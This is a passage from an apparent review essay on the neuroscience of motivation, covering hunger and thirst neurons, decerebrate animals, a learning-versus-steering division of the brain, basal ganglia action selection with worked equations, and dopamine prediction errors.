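Aponte and colleagues (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, made AGRP neurons in mice sensitive to light and then used light to activate them. Activating only 800 of these neurons made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. The effect grew with the number of light-sensitive neurons and with the frequency and duration of the stimulation. The mice ate rather than drank, even though they had no training and had never experienced the stimulation before. Mice therefore don't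 have to learn the connection between these neurons and feeding from the effects of the stimulation.

When a hungry mouse detects food, the activity of its AgRP neurons falls, and most of the fall comes before eating can restore the body's energy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they are active and recorded the glow through an optical fibre. When they put a pellet of chow in the cage of a fasted mouse, AgRP activity dropped within seconds. On average, 96 per cent of the drop came before the first bite. Every mouse showed the drop on its first trial, while a rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, also found that signs of food reduced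 the activity of these neurons.

The size of the drop in AgRP activity depended on what the mouse was likely to get. Peanut butter had a larger effect than chow. Peanut butter that the mouse could see and smell but not reach had a somewhat smaller effect than peanut butter it could eat. The smell alone, from a covered dish under the cage, had a slight effect that disappeared within eight minutes. When Chen and colleagues took the chow away after two minutes, AgRP activity recovered, but far more slowly than it had fallen.

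These results fit the idea that the neurons' activity shifts from reflecting the body's present shortage to reflecting the shortage that would remain after the expected meal, which is roughly D(H + K̂). Mice that had eaten as much as they wanted showed no response to chow, as the formula predicts if they had no shortage to reduce. But peanut butter still lowered their AgRP activity by about a quarter, which the formula does not predict under the same assumption. Either these mice were further from their set points than they seemed, or the neurons also respond to how attractive a food is.

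At least part of the estimate seems to come from experience. Chocolate lowered AgRP activity on the first trial in mice that had never encountered it, so they could identify it as food without having eaten it. But by the fourth trial, activity dropped more than twice as fast.

If food silences AgRP neurons, it is puzzling that they cause eating. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes the eating to neuropeptide Y, another molecule the neurons release, whose effect continues after they go quiet. Chen and colleagues had considered a different explanation, that AgRP activity feels bad and a mouse learns that the feeling returns if it finds food but does not eat.

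The evidence on whether AgRP neuron activity feels bad is mixed. Betley and colleagues found that mice avoided having these neurons activated, which supports Hull. But Berridge cites an experiment in which mice worked to turn them on, and he suspects that unnatural patterns of stimulation explain some of the avoidance. The stimulation experiments consistently show that AgRP neurons make mice pursue food, but their results conflict on whether mice do so to end an unpleasant state.

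### Thirst neurons

Thirst depends on a similar group of cells in the subfornical organ, a small structure that monitors the blood. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded from these cells in mice that had gone a night without water. The cells were highly active until the first lick, when their activity started to fall, and it dropped sharply within a minute. The mice stopped drinking at about the time it returned to normal. Yet five minutes after they started drinking, the concentration of their blood had not changed. When Zimmerman and colleagues silenced the cells with light, thirsty mice didn't drink, but they drank within about two minutes of the light going off.

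The cells also respond before a water shortage begins. Digesting a meal draws water from the blood. When hungry mice ate dry food, their thirst cells became more active before their blood became more concentrated. This may be why animals drink mostly at meals.

The estimate behind these changes is crude. Very salty water at first lowered activity as much as fresh water did, and a signal from further down the gut seems to have corrected the error after about a minute. A piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth also lowered activity, but licking an empty bottle had no effect.

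Unlike AgRP neurons, the thirst neurons did not respond to the sight of water or to cues the mice had learned to associate with it. Their estimate seems to depend on what is already in the mouth. But learned predictions affect other parts of the system that controls the body's water. Neuroscience News' *Neurons Anticipate Body's Response to Food and Water* (2016) reports that cues for water lower activity within seconds in neurons that release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water.

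Switching hunger and thirst neurons on or off changes what an animal seeks, so these neurons seem to be a site of evaluation. Predictions also change their activity, but probably form elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that a circuit upstream of the AgRP neurons stores the link between a food's smell and its nutritional content, and *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes a pathway from smell that may carry such predictive signals. An experimenter might therefore be able to disrupt an animal's predictions about food without disrupting its drive to eat.

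Showing that motivation is computationally separable from the world model would require a further test. Stimulating AgRP neurons with light makes a mouse want food, but researchers cannot tell from how much it eats whether its expectations about where food is, or how filling it is, stayed the same.

### What survives without a forebrain or a cortex

Long before anyone could record from AgRP neurons, researchers tested how much motivated behaviour an animal keeps after losing most of its brain. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren studied rats whose lower brainstem had been cut off from the forebrain, including the hypothalamus. When they put fluids directly into the rats' mouths, the rats swallowed some tastes and rejected others, with the same mouth movements as intact rats. When hungry, the rats also accepted a taste that they had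 rejected when full.

The rats therefore adjusted their response to food to suit the state of their bodies, even though hunger neurons in the hypothalamus could no longer influence their mouths. But they did not learn to avoid a taste that had come before illness. Intact rats learn this readily. The ability is called bait shyness because it makes wild rats hard to poison with bait a second time.

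Decerebrate rats lose much more than this one kind of learning. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren compared ten decerebrate rats with twelve intact ones on a range of simple tests. Grooming was the decerebrate rats' only spontaneous activity, though they often overreacted to stimuli with well-coordinated movements. They could accept food in the mouth but did not look for it. By the signs of motivation given at the start of this report, such as trying different routes to an outcome, they had lost most of their motivation for food.

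An absence of bait shyness could come from an inability to keep a memory for long enough, so it does not establish that the brainstem evaluates and the forebrain predicts. *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997) lends some support to the memory explanation. Intact rats licked more for strong sugar solution than for weak, even when the two came on different days. Decerebrate rats did so only when the two alternated within a session. They could compare a taste with a recent one, but showed no sign of comparing it with one from the previous day.

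Grill and Norgren's second study also shows the risk of inferring functions from damage. Another ten rats had a higher cut, which left them the thalamus, a relay station deep in the forebrain. These rats had more of their brains connected than the decerebrate rats, yet they responded to tastes only with the rejection movements that bitter quinine normally produces. Without the results from the decerebrate rats, someone might have concluded that accepting food requires the upper forebrain.

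Cats that lose only the cortex keep far more of their normal behaviour. Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell removed the cortex on both sides in newborn cats and followed them into adulthood (*Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy*, 1976). The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately, and females mated and cared for their young. The cats used sight and touch to deal with the space around them, and two learned to choose between visual patterns in a T-shaped maze.

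A cat without a cortex can seek food and mates, and can learn at least one simple link between a sight and an arm of a maze. Two cats are too few to show how much the operation impaired visual learning, and none of these behaviors shows whether the cats had a world model they could use for several purposes. The cats also lost their cortex in infancy, when other brain regions are most able to take over its functions. They kept the striatum and other structures below the cortex that contribute to learning, so the operation did not leave them with drives alone.

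### A learning part and a steering part

These findings helped inspire a bolder claim about the whole brain. In *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. This part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies. Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem because it sends the learning part the rewards and other signals that determine what that part learns to do.

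Byrnes argues that an animal needs innate detectors for some sights as well as a visual cortex that learns. Mice, for example, run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will learn this, so it can't wire them to the circuit for running away. The innate response therefore needs its own innate detector, and Byrnes points to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem that processes sights separately from the cortex.

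Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, propose nearly the same division, based on new atlases of the mouse brain that sort cells by the genes they use. Most neurons are in learning regions such as the cortex and cerebellum, but the steering regions, which include the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures, have the greatest variety of neuron types. Larger learning regions mostly contain more copies of the same few types, while in steering regions the number of types rises rapidly with the number of neurons.

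Chen and Macosko explain this by what each part has to store. Identical units can run a general learning procedure because their content comes from experience. The same kind of cortical tissue can handle faces or music, depending on its inputs. Each innate response has its own triggers, timing and muscles, so it needs its own evolved circuit, often with new types of cell. They compare the steering part to a chess program's reward function, which registers only wins and losses while the rest of the program learns to play.

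The atlases are good evidence that the genome specifies some regions in much more detail than others, but weaker evidence about what those regions do. Chen and Macosko's main example of a steering circuit is the one for swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles and adjusts for breathing. That circuit is innate and intricate, but it is mostly a policy and doesn't assign worth to anything. An unknown share of the cell types in the brainstem must serve policies like this.

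The claim also resembles the "triune brain", a 1960s theory that evolution added an emotional layer and then a rational one to a reptilian core. Biologists have rejected that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. Byrnes, like Chen and Macosko, accepts this and replies that both of the proposed subsystems are ancient. Even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. The reply is convincing about evolutionary history, but it does not settle where the boundary between the subsystems lies, and the two accounts place it slightly differently. Chen and Macosko assign the pallidum, part of a group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia, to the steering subsystem, while Byrnes assigns most of the basal ganglia to the learning subsystem.

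Experience also changes the steering regions. Yang, Atasoy and colleagues, in *Hunger states switch a flip-flop memory circuit*, found that food deprivation alters connections in the circuit that controls AgRP neurons. The neurons can then hold their new state. Chen and Macosko reply that evolution has fixed in advance how such connections change, much as a tax program updates the figures in a form without rewriting its rules. That is plausible for a switch between hunger and satiety, but it does not cover the larger reorganisation that can follow early damage. According to the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice starve to death if they lose their AgRP neurons, but mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally.

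The faster response to chocolate suggests that learned signals also flow into the steering regions. Byrnes's account allows for this, since he expects the steering part to depend on the learning part for information about anything the genome could not anticipate. But this dependence means that how an adult animal's steering part evaluates outcomes depends partly on what the animal has learned.

The main problem with using this division to separate evaluation from prediction is that it divides innate from learned, and some innate circuits make predictions. The mouse's dark-shape detector, for instance, treats a pattern of light as a sign of attack, and an unlearned preference for sweetness treats a taste as a sign of energy. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that still migrate according to day length, although the plants they eat grow according to temperature and now come out earlier because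 the climate is warming. They present this as an innate drive that has become harmful. But the caribou may want the same plants as ever and migrate at the wrong time because their inherited forecast of when the plants will appear is out of date.

Learned evaluations are just as common. A rat that presses a bar because pressing has paid off in the past may have a stored value for that action, which would belong to the learning part. If Byrnes and Chen and Macosko are right about the anatomy, evaluation and prediction each occur in both of the parts they distinguish.

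## Action selection in the basal ganglia

A mouse's hunger and thirst neurons can be active at the same time, but if food is at one end of its cage and water is at the other, it can't go to both at once. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this a selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems compete for the same limited resource. Here the systems are circuits that can each produce one kind of behaviour, such as feeding, drinking or escape, and the resource is the animal's muscles.

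In a good solution, the priority of each action should depend on the animal's surroundings as well as its internal state, so that even a faint sign of danger can interrupt a meal. The selected action should have full use of the muscles, because an animal that tries to eat and flee at once does neither well. The selected action also needs some persistence. A few mouthfuls make an animal slightly less hungry, so if the greater need always won, even by a small margin, an animal that was both hungry and thirsty would keep walking back and forth between food and water.

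### A central switch

One way to settle these conflicts is for every system to inhibit every other, so that the most active one silences the rest. This takes n(n − 1) connections for n systems, so ten systems need 90 and an eleventh adds 20 more. If each system instead sends one connection to a central switch and receives one back, ten systems need only 20 connections and an eleventh adds two. Evolution can also modify a separate switch without disturbing the circuits for feeding or escape. Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia are the central switch of the vertebrate brain, though they expect that a good deal of selection also happens elsewhere.

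The proposed switch works by removing a block. At rest, the output cells of the basal ganglia fire continuously and inhibit the brainstem's motor centres, such as those for walking, feeding and eye movements. This is called tonic inhibition. When the feeding system becomes active, it sends a command straight to the motor centres, but the inhibition stops the command from taking effect. The feeding system also signals the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, often through branches of the same fibres. Striatal cells for feeding then inhibit the output cells for feeding, which stop firing, and the command takes effect. Another input structure, the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output cells for all actions, which keeps the other actions blocked.

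Redgrave and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs left a rat's orienting movements permanently unblocked. The rat seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched its whiskers and biting it if possible, even after repeated touches. It still coordinated its head and mouth well, so circuits outside the basal ganglia must control the details of this movement. If the block stays on for every action, an animal hardly moves unless a particularly strong stimulus rouses it.

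### A worked example

The Sheffield group turned this proposal into a mathematical model two years later. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* (2001) represents the strength of each request as a single number, its salience. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II*, simulated the circuit and found that the largest salience always produced the smallest output. A switch of this kind needs that result because its output is inhibitory, so the smallest output inhibits the strongest request least.

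A simplified version shows how this happens. Let sᵢ be the salience of action i, and let S be the sum of all the saliences. The inhibitory output for action i is

yᵢ = 0.2 + 0.4S − sᵢ

where negative results count as zero. The 0.2 is the output at rest, 0.4S is the general excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, and sᵢ is the inhibition that the striatum directs at one action. These constants make the arithmetic easy and are not the ones in the 2001 model. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), which uses an extended version of the model, converts each output into a gate by comparing it with the output at rest:

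eᵢ = 1 − yᵢ / 0.2

A gate of 1 means the action is fully released, and a gate of 0 means it is blocked. Results below 0 count as 0.

Suppose an animal is hungry, slightly thirsty and in no obvious danger, and then a dark shape appears overhead. Only the salience of escape changes:

| Action | Salience before | Output | Gate | Salience after | Output | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
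| Drinking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Escape | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the shape appears, S is 1, so the general excitation adds 0.4 to every output. Only feeding has enough salience to cancel both this excitation and the resting output. Once the shape appears, S rises to 1.9 and the excitation adds 0.76. The animal stops eating, although it is as hungry as before and the request to feed is just as strong.

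The simplified version also fails in two ways. First, it can select two actions at once. If feeding and drinking both have a salience of 0.6 and escape stays at 0.1, feeding and drinking each get a gate of 0.4, so the animal begins both. Even the full model never cleanly selected one of two strong, evenly matched requests in the 2024 simulations. Second, the simplified version has nothing to stop the animal from dithering between actions. The full model counters this with a loop through the thalamus that boosts whichever action is already under way. At most, a challenger needed 1.76 times the salience of the current action to displace it.

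The other failure occurs when many actions compete at once. If feeding has a salience of 0.6 and nine other actions have 0.1 each, the general excitation rises to 0.6 and blocks every action, including feeding. In the 2001 model, a second pathway through the globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia, prevents this by adjusting the excitation to the number of competing actions.

### What the switch leaves out

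These equations have no term for food, water or danger, or for what will happen if the animal eats. The 2024 study says of the model in general that the selector "doesn't need to know what the option is". The model's switch receives only a salience, which combines the results of any evaluation and prediction that came before. Like the stored value Q at the start of this report, a salience does not show how it was produced. It might even come from an innate link between a smell and biting, with no prediction at all.

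Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, tested how much behaviour such a switch can support. Their model controlled a small wheeled robot with a gripper, in a walled arena meant to resemble an unfamiliar enclosure with a food dish in the middle. Foil-covered cylinders stood for food and lit corners for safe places to eat. The robot had five possible actions: seeking a wall, following a wall, seeking a cylinder, picking one up and putting one down. Each action's salience was a weighted sum of a few signals, which indicated whether a wall, cylinder or lit corner was nearby, whether the gripper held anything, how high the robot's simulated hunger and fear were, and whether the action was already under way.

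In a typical run from the 2024 study, the robot first went to a wall and followed it. After about 50 seconds, its fear had fallen and its hunger had risen, and it switched to looking for a cylinder. It picked one up, carried it to the wall, followed the wall to a lit corner and put the cylinder down. This reduced its hunger, so it went back to avoiding open ground until it grew hungry again. The robot persisted, responded to its internal state and performed its actions in a useful order, but it did not predict what any action would lead to. Its designers had set the weights by hand, so the knowledge of which action suits which situation was tacit, as in a goose's egg-rolling.

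At some low settings of simulated dopamine, the robot often failed to raise its arm after trying to pick up a cylinder. Its sensors then registered the lowered arm as an obstacle. The robot did not identify the obstacle as its own arm, and it circled slowly until the trial ended.

A real striatum has much richer inputs than the robot's switch. According to Fiore and colleagues, the lower part of the striatum receives signals about the worth of objects from the amygdala, places from the hippocampus, and future outcomes from the prefrontal cortex. In rats, the number of cells carrying the information falls about tenfold from cortex to striatum, and about a thousandfold from striatum to output cells. Some of the compression into a single salience may therefore happen inside the basal ganglia. The claim that selection needs no world model applies only to the last step, and the basal ganglia as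 a whole may still use predictions.

### Vigour and learned movement

Gates in the model can be partly open, so they control how vigorously an animal moves as well as what it does. Dopamine strengthens the striatum's inhibition of the output cells. If a shortage of dopamine reduced that inhibition by a fifth in the example above, the output for feeding before the dark shape appears would be 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.48 = 0.12, and the gate for feeding would fall from 1 to 0.4. The animal would still eat, but sluggishly.

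The robot behaved much like this, because the program multiplied each movement command by its gate. When simulated dopamine was set well below normal, the robot moved slowly. At the lowest setting, it spent an average of 38 seconds of each two-minute trial motionless, despite having enough motivation to act. Stronger hunger partly made up for the low dopamine. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* reports that lampreys, which are jawless, eel-like fish, also move less and react more slowly after losing dopamine, and people with Parkinson's disease have comparable symptoms.

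Other results are harder to reconcile with a simple switch. In the traditional account, the direct pathway from the striatum releases movement, and the indirect pathway, which passes through the external globus pallidus, suppresses it. But both pathways are active during voluntary movement. *The External Globus Pallidus is a Basal Ganglia Output Hub* reports that stimulating the striatal cells that begin the indirect pathway can make an animal walk. It also describes cells in the external globus pallidus that are active during skilled forelimb movements but not during walking. Stimulating these cells disrupted the forelimb movements but did not affect walking. The basal ganglia seem to influence particular skilled movements as they happen, as well as helping an animal choose between walking and reaching.

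The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* favours an alternative in which the basal ganglia adjust many motor pathways in parallel and by degrees, and the final choice happens further downstream. Lee, Wang and Sabatini (2020), in *Anatomically segregated basal ganglia pathways allow parallel behavioral modulation*, found that the striatum's map of motor actions continues through all the output structures and beyond, which would allow such parallel adjustment.

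These findings do not rule out selection, and *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection* (Coizet and Ambroggi, 2024) still describes a role in basic selection as widely accepted. But the findings make it unlikely that the basal ganglia only pass or block commands that other regions have fully worked out. Knowing how to perform a skilled reach is part of the animal's policy, however, and need not involve a world model.

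### Lampreys and insects

Lampreys belong to the oldest surviving group of vertebrates, which separated from the line leading to mammals about 560 million years ago. If lampreys and mammals share a circuit, their common ancestor probably had it too. *Evolution of the subcortical circuits controlling goal-directed behaviour* (Stephenson-Jones, 2012) looked for the basal ganglia in the lamprey brain using three methods. Tract tracing follows a substance along nerve fibres to show where they lead. Immunohistochemistry uses antibodies to show which signalling molecules a cell contains. Whole-cell recording measures the electrical activity of single neurons.

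The lamprey has all the main parts of the basal ganglia, including both the direct and the indirect pathway. It also shares small details with rodents. Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia*, report that in both animals, when fibres from the cortex, or the pallium in the lamprey, send a series of signals to the striatum, each signal has a larger effect than the one before. The effect shrinks over the series when the signals come from the thalamus.

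Grillner and colleagues suggest that evolution added behaviours mainly by copying this circuit. A lamprey would have a few copies for actions such as swimming, steering and feeding, and a monkey would have many more. The lamprey's output goes mainly to the brainstem, according to *Circuits regulating pleasure and happiness*, while in mammals most of it goes through the thalamus to the cortex. Mammals have kept the brainstem route, which may be why cats without a cortex can still look for food and eat it.

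The lamprey work is strong evidence that the circuit is old, but weaker evidence that it has always been a switch, because most of the work concerns wiring and the properties of cells. Grillner and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand what gives one behaviour priority over another, and that downstream circuits might settle some conflicts, such as whether to turn left or right.

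Fiore and colleagues propose an even older origin for the basal ganglia, in circuits of the last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates, which lived more than 540 million years ago. Insects have no basal ganglia, but Fiore and colleagues argue that the insect central complex, a group of connected structures in the middle of the brain, derives from the same circuits. In both groups, the time and order in which stem cells produce the neurons help determine what each neuron becomes. Both structures contain parallel loops, rely heavily on inhibition, and change their activity in response to dopamine.

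The effects of damage are similar too. In vertebrates, damage to the basal ganglia can make movement slow or impossible. Venom that inhibits the central complex leaves an insect unable to start voluntary movements, and fruit flies with a malformed central complex walk slowly and in circles. A cockroach whose brain has lost contact with its nerve cord still walks when something touches its abdomen, but it can't change direction in response to anything new.

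The detailed comparison is less certain. Fiore and colleagues match the output of the basal ganglia to the ellipsoid body, one part of the insect central complex, but acknowledge that its internal pathways were not fully known. They suggest that a small structure called the Gall is the insect version of the subthalamic nucleus, but they could not say exactly where in the ellipsoid body its fibres end.

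Many of the similarities could also have evolved twice. Redgrave and colleagues' argument about the number of connections applies to any animal with many competing behaviours, so a central switch would be useful to all of them, and parallel channels that inhibit one another are a natural way to build one. The shared pattern of development is better evidence of common descent, but birth order also helps determine neuron identity in brain regions not involved in selection. The two structures may also select different kinds of things, since much of the central complex represents the insect's heading and steers it, which is more a choice between directions than between feeding and fleeing. The two structures plausibly have partly similar functions, but a shared origin is still speculative.

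### Separate circuits for selection and evaluation

Lampreys have another circuit in the basal ganglia that influences dopamine neurons rather than controlling movement directly. Stephenson-Jones, Kardamakis and colleagues (2013), in *Independent circuits in the basal ganglia*, traced it from a group of cells in the globus pallidus to the lateral habenula, a small structure that indirectly inhibits dopamine neurons. Unlike the output cells that block movement, these pallidal cells excite their target, so when they are more active, the dopamine neurons are less active.

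Patches of the striatum called striosomes inhibit the pallidal cells, which allows the dopamine neurons to fire, but the pallium can excite the pallidal cells, which restrains the dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons in turn inhibit the pallidal cells. Stephenson-Jones and colleagues conclude that this circuit evaluates the outcomes of actions in parallel with the pathways that select actions.

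The lamprey results establish how the cells connect and affect one another, but not what the circuit does when a lamprey succeeds or fails at something. In mice, Stephenson-Jones, Yu and colleagues found that the corresponding pallidal cells are essential for evaluating outcomes (*A basal ganglia circuit for evaluating action outcomes*, 2016). According to Neuroscience News' *Was it Better or Worse Than You Expected?*, these cells fire less when an action turns out better than the animal expected. The dopamine neurons can then become more active, which encourages the animal to repeat the action.

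In this circuit, selecting an action and evaluating its result are anatomically separate, but the circuit's signal depends on both evaluation and prediction. If a mouse gets two pellets after expecting one, the pallidal cells should fire less than usual. If it expected three, they should fire more. The signal would also change if the mouse still expected two pellets but came to like them less. Someone who recorded only from these cells could not tell a change in what the mouse wants from a change in what it expects.

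The two circuits also affect each other. Both begin in the striatum, and the evaluation circuit controls dopamine neurons that send fibres back to it. Dopamine acts there as a teaching signal that changes later selections. Some of the effects are faster than learning. In an experiment reported by The Transmitter, researchers used light to activate two kinds of striosomal cell in mice. Activating one kind reduced dopamine release and movement, and activating the other increased both. The study's markers missed some striosomal cells, so the map of these pathways is incomplete.

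A direct route from dopamine neurons to the motor centres could partly explain such an effect. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner, 2022) describes single dopamine neurons, in lampreys and mammals, that send one branch to the striatum and another to the motor centres below it. When a striking stimulus makes these neurons fire, the motor centres become more responsive before the striatum can influence them.

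## Dopamine teaches both values and facts

Dopamine makes an animal readier to move, and it also teaches the animal by changing connections between neurons. Much of this teaching seems to depend on surprise, but researchers disagree about which surprises dopamine neurons respond to. If they respond only to rewards that are better or worse than expected, they can teach an animal what is worth pursuing, but not much about how its surroundings work. If they also respond to unexpected events that have no value to the animal, dopamine helps to teach both.

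### The reward prediction error

In the 1980s, Sutton and Barto developed a method of learning values from experience called temporal difference learning. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ compares what it has found with what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The result, δ (delta), is the reward prediction error. As before, r is the reward on arrival in s′, V is the stored value of a state, and γ is the discount factor. The agent then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

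Suppose a monkey sees a light come on at unpredictable times and gets one unit of juice after each light. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the monkey adds a tenth of each error to the value of the state it has just left. It can't tell when juice will come while it waits for the light, so for simplicity, let the value of waiting stay at 0.

| Trial | V(light) at the start | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
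|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, juice comes | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, juice comes | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, no juice | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The error on the first trial raises V(light) from 0 to 0.1. Over many trials, V(light) approaches 1, and the error shifts from the time of the juice to the time of the light. If the juice then doesn't come, a negative error lowers V(light) to 0.9.

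Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. In an untrained monkey, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired after the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, even though nothing else marked the time. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons showed such responses.

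Later experiments tested whether these bursts cause learning. A rat that already knows a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound that comes on with the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

Value in this theory is itself a prediction, since V(light) is a forecast of how much reward will follow the light. A brain signal can therefore depend on predictions of reward even if the animal doesn't predict which events will happen. V(light) would be 1 whether the light came before juice or before an equally good piece of apple, and the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded in much the same way to both. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was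 thirsty. They expected other brain structures to keep track of what the reward was.

### Errors about sounds that mean nothing

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested whether dopamine also tracks prediction errors about events without value. They used sensory preconditioning, in which an animal learns that one neutral cue comes before another, and only later learns that the second cue brings food. If the animal then looks for food at the first cue, it has probably combined the two associations.

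The rats heard four ten-second sounds, A, B, C and D. In each of two sessions, they heard A followed by B six times and C followed by D six times, and got no food. In six later sessions, two sugar pellets followed B, and no food followed D. In the final test, the rats heard A and C, neither of which had come just before food. Costa and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in 14 rats, in two parts of the striatum, the core of the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum.

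At first, all four sounds produced similar bursts of dopamine. The bursts shrank with repetition, which the loss of novelty alone could explain. But they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding sound, than for A and C. This difference appeared in both the nucleus accumbens (F = 20.14, P = 0.0006) and the dorsomedial striatum (P = 0.004). P is the probability of a difference at least this large if predictability had no effect.

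Tests on two more groups of rats helped rule out simpler explanations. With five rats, Costa and colleagues reversed the order halfway through a third session, so that B came before A and D before C. The bursts to B and D returned at once, while those to A and C shrank slightly (P = 0.018 for the effect of predictability). With six other rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. B and D were as familiar as before and still came second, but dopamine rose again in response to them (P = 0.047). The rise took longer than usual, between one and three seconds. The rats had evidently learned which second sound to expect, not just that a second sound was coming.

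Once food was involved, dopamine in the same regions followed the ordinary reward prediction error. In the nucleus accumbens, the response to the pellets fell over the six sessions and the response to B rose (P < 0.0001). The same change was weaker and slower in the dorsomedial striatum.

Costa and colleagues argue that the bursts to A and C did not reflect the sounds' value, because they shrank. If the sounds had value, perhaps because any new sound might carry useful information, the bursts should have grown, as the burst to B did when it came to predict food. A value that wears off as a sound becomes familiar could explain the shrinking, but it would not explain the response to the swapped sounds unless an unfamiliar *pair* of sounds also had value. To detect an unfamiliar pair, the rat must already have stored the familiar ones.

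Stimulation experiments support the same conclusion. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning that one event follows another, with or without reward. If a burst of dopamine simply added value to whatever came before it, the earlier cues should have become valuable. They did not, and the rats instead associated them with the events that followed.

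Dopamine neurons also respond to errors about what a reward is like. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when the number of drops of reward increased and also when only the flavour changed. Some theorists explain such results by proposing several reward channels, each with its own prediction error. This could explain the response to a change of flavour, but not how animals learn a link between two sounds that have never come with any reward.

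### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Before the final test, Costa and colleagues silenced cells in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in eight of the 14 rats. They wanted to see whether inferring that food might follow A depends on different tissue from remembering that it follows B. The eight rats had an engineered receptor in this region, and an injected drug acted on the receptor to silence the cells. The other six got the same drug but did not have the receptor. The researchers measured expectation by how long a rat kept its head in the food port during each sound.

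| Group | B compared with D (trained directly) | A compared with C (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, 6 rats | More time during B, P = 0.031 | More time during A, P = 0.031 |
| Silenced, 8 rats | More time during B, P = 0.008 | No reliable difference, P = 0.313 |

The silenced rats still expected food at B but no longer showed the inference from A. The rats had learned everything before the injection, so the drug must have disrupted their use of that knowledge rather than the learning itself.

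The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A reliable difference in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. When Costa and colleagues compared the groups directly, by counting the rats that clearly favoured A over C, P was 0.043 on a one-sided test. But earlier studies that inactivated this region in other ways had found the same effect, so the effect is more credible than it would be if the only evidence were these 14 rats.

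The researchers' choice of rats also helped produce the result for B. They kept only rats that responded at least twice as much to B as to D in reminder trials on the test day, when the drug was already active. This rule would have removed any rats in which silencing badly impaired the response to B. But it removed 3 of 11 silenced rats and 4 of 10 controls, so silencing doesn't seem to have made rats more likely to fail it.

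The dopamine recordings from this test are harder to interpret. If dopamine followed inferred value, the control rats should have released more of it at A than at C, and an earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fired more at A. Costa and colleagues found no such difference in release (P = 0.326), although the rats' behaviour did distinguish the two sounds. Silencing reduced the response to A in the nucleus accumbens (P = 0.043 compared with controls) without clearly changing the responses to the other sounds. Costa and colleagues suggest that the response to A depended on inference, while the similar-sized response to C depended on a vague resemblance to other sounds. That would fit the silencing result, but the control rats did not show the most direct sign of inferred value, a larger response to A than to C.

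Even if the whole result holds up, it is only half of a double dissociation, and using two memories together may simply be harder than using one.

### Repeating an action because it is familiar

Dopamine can also teach an animal to repeat its past actions. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied mice that heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether most tones were low or high. The researchers recorded dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part.

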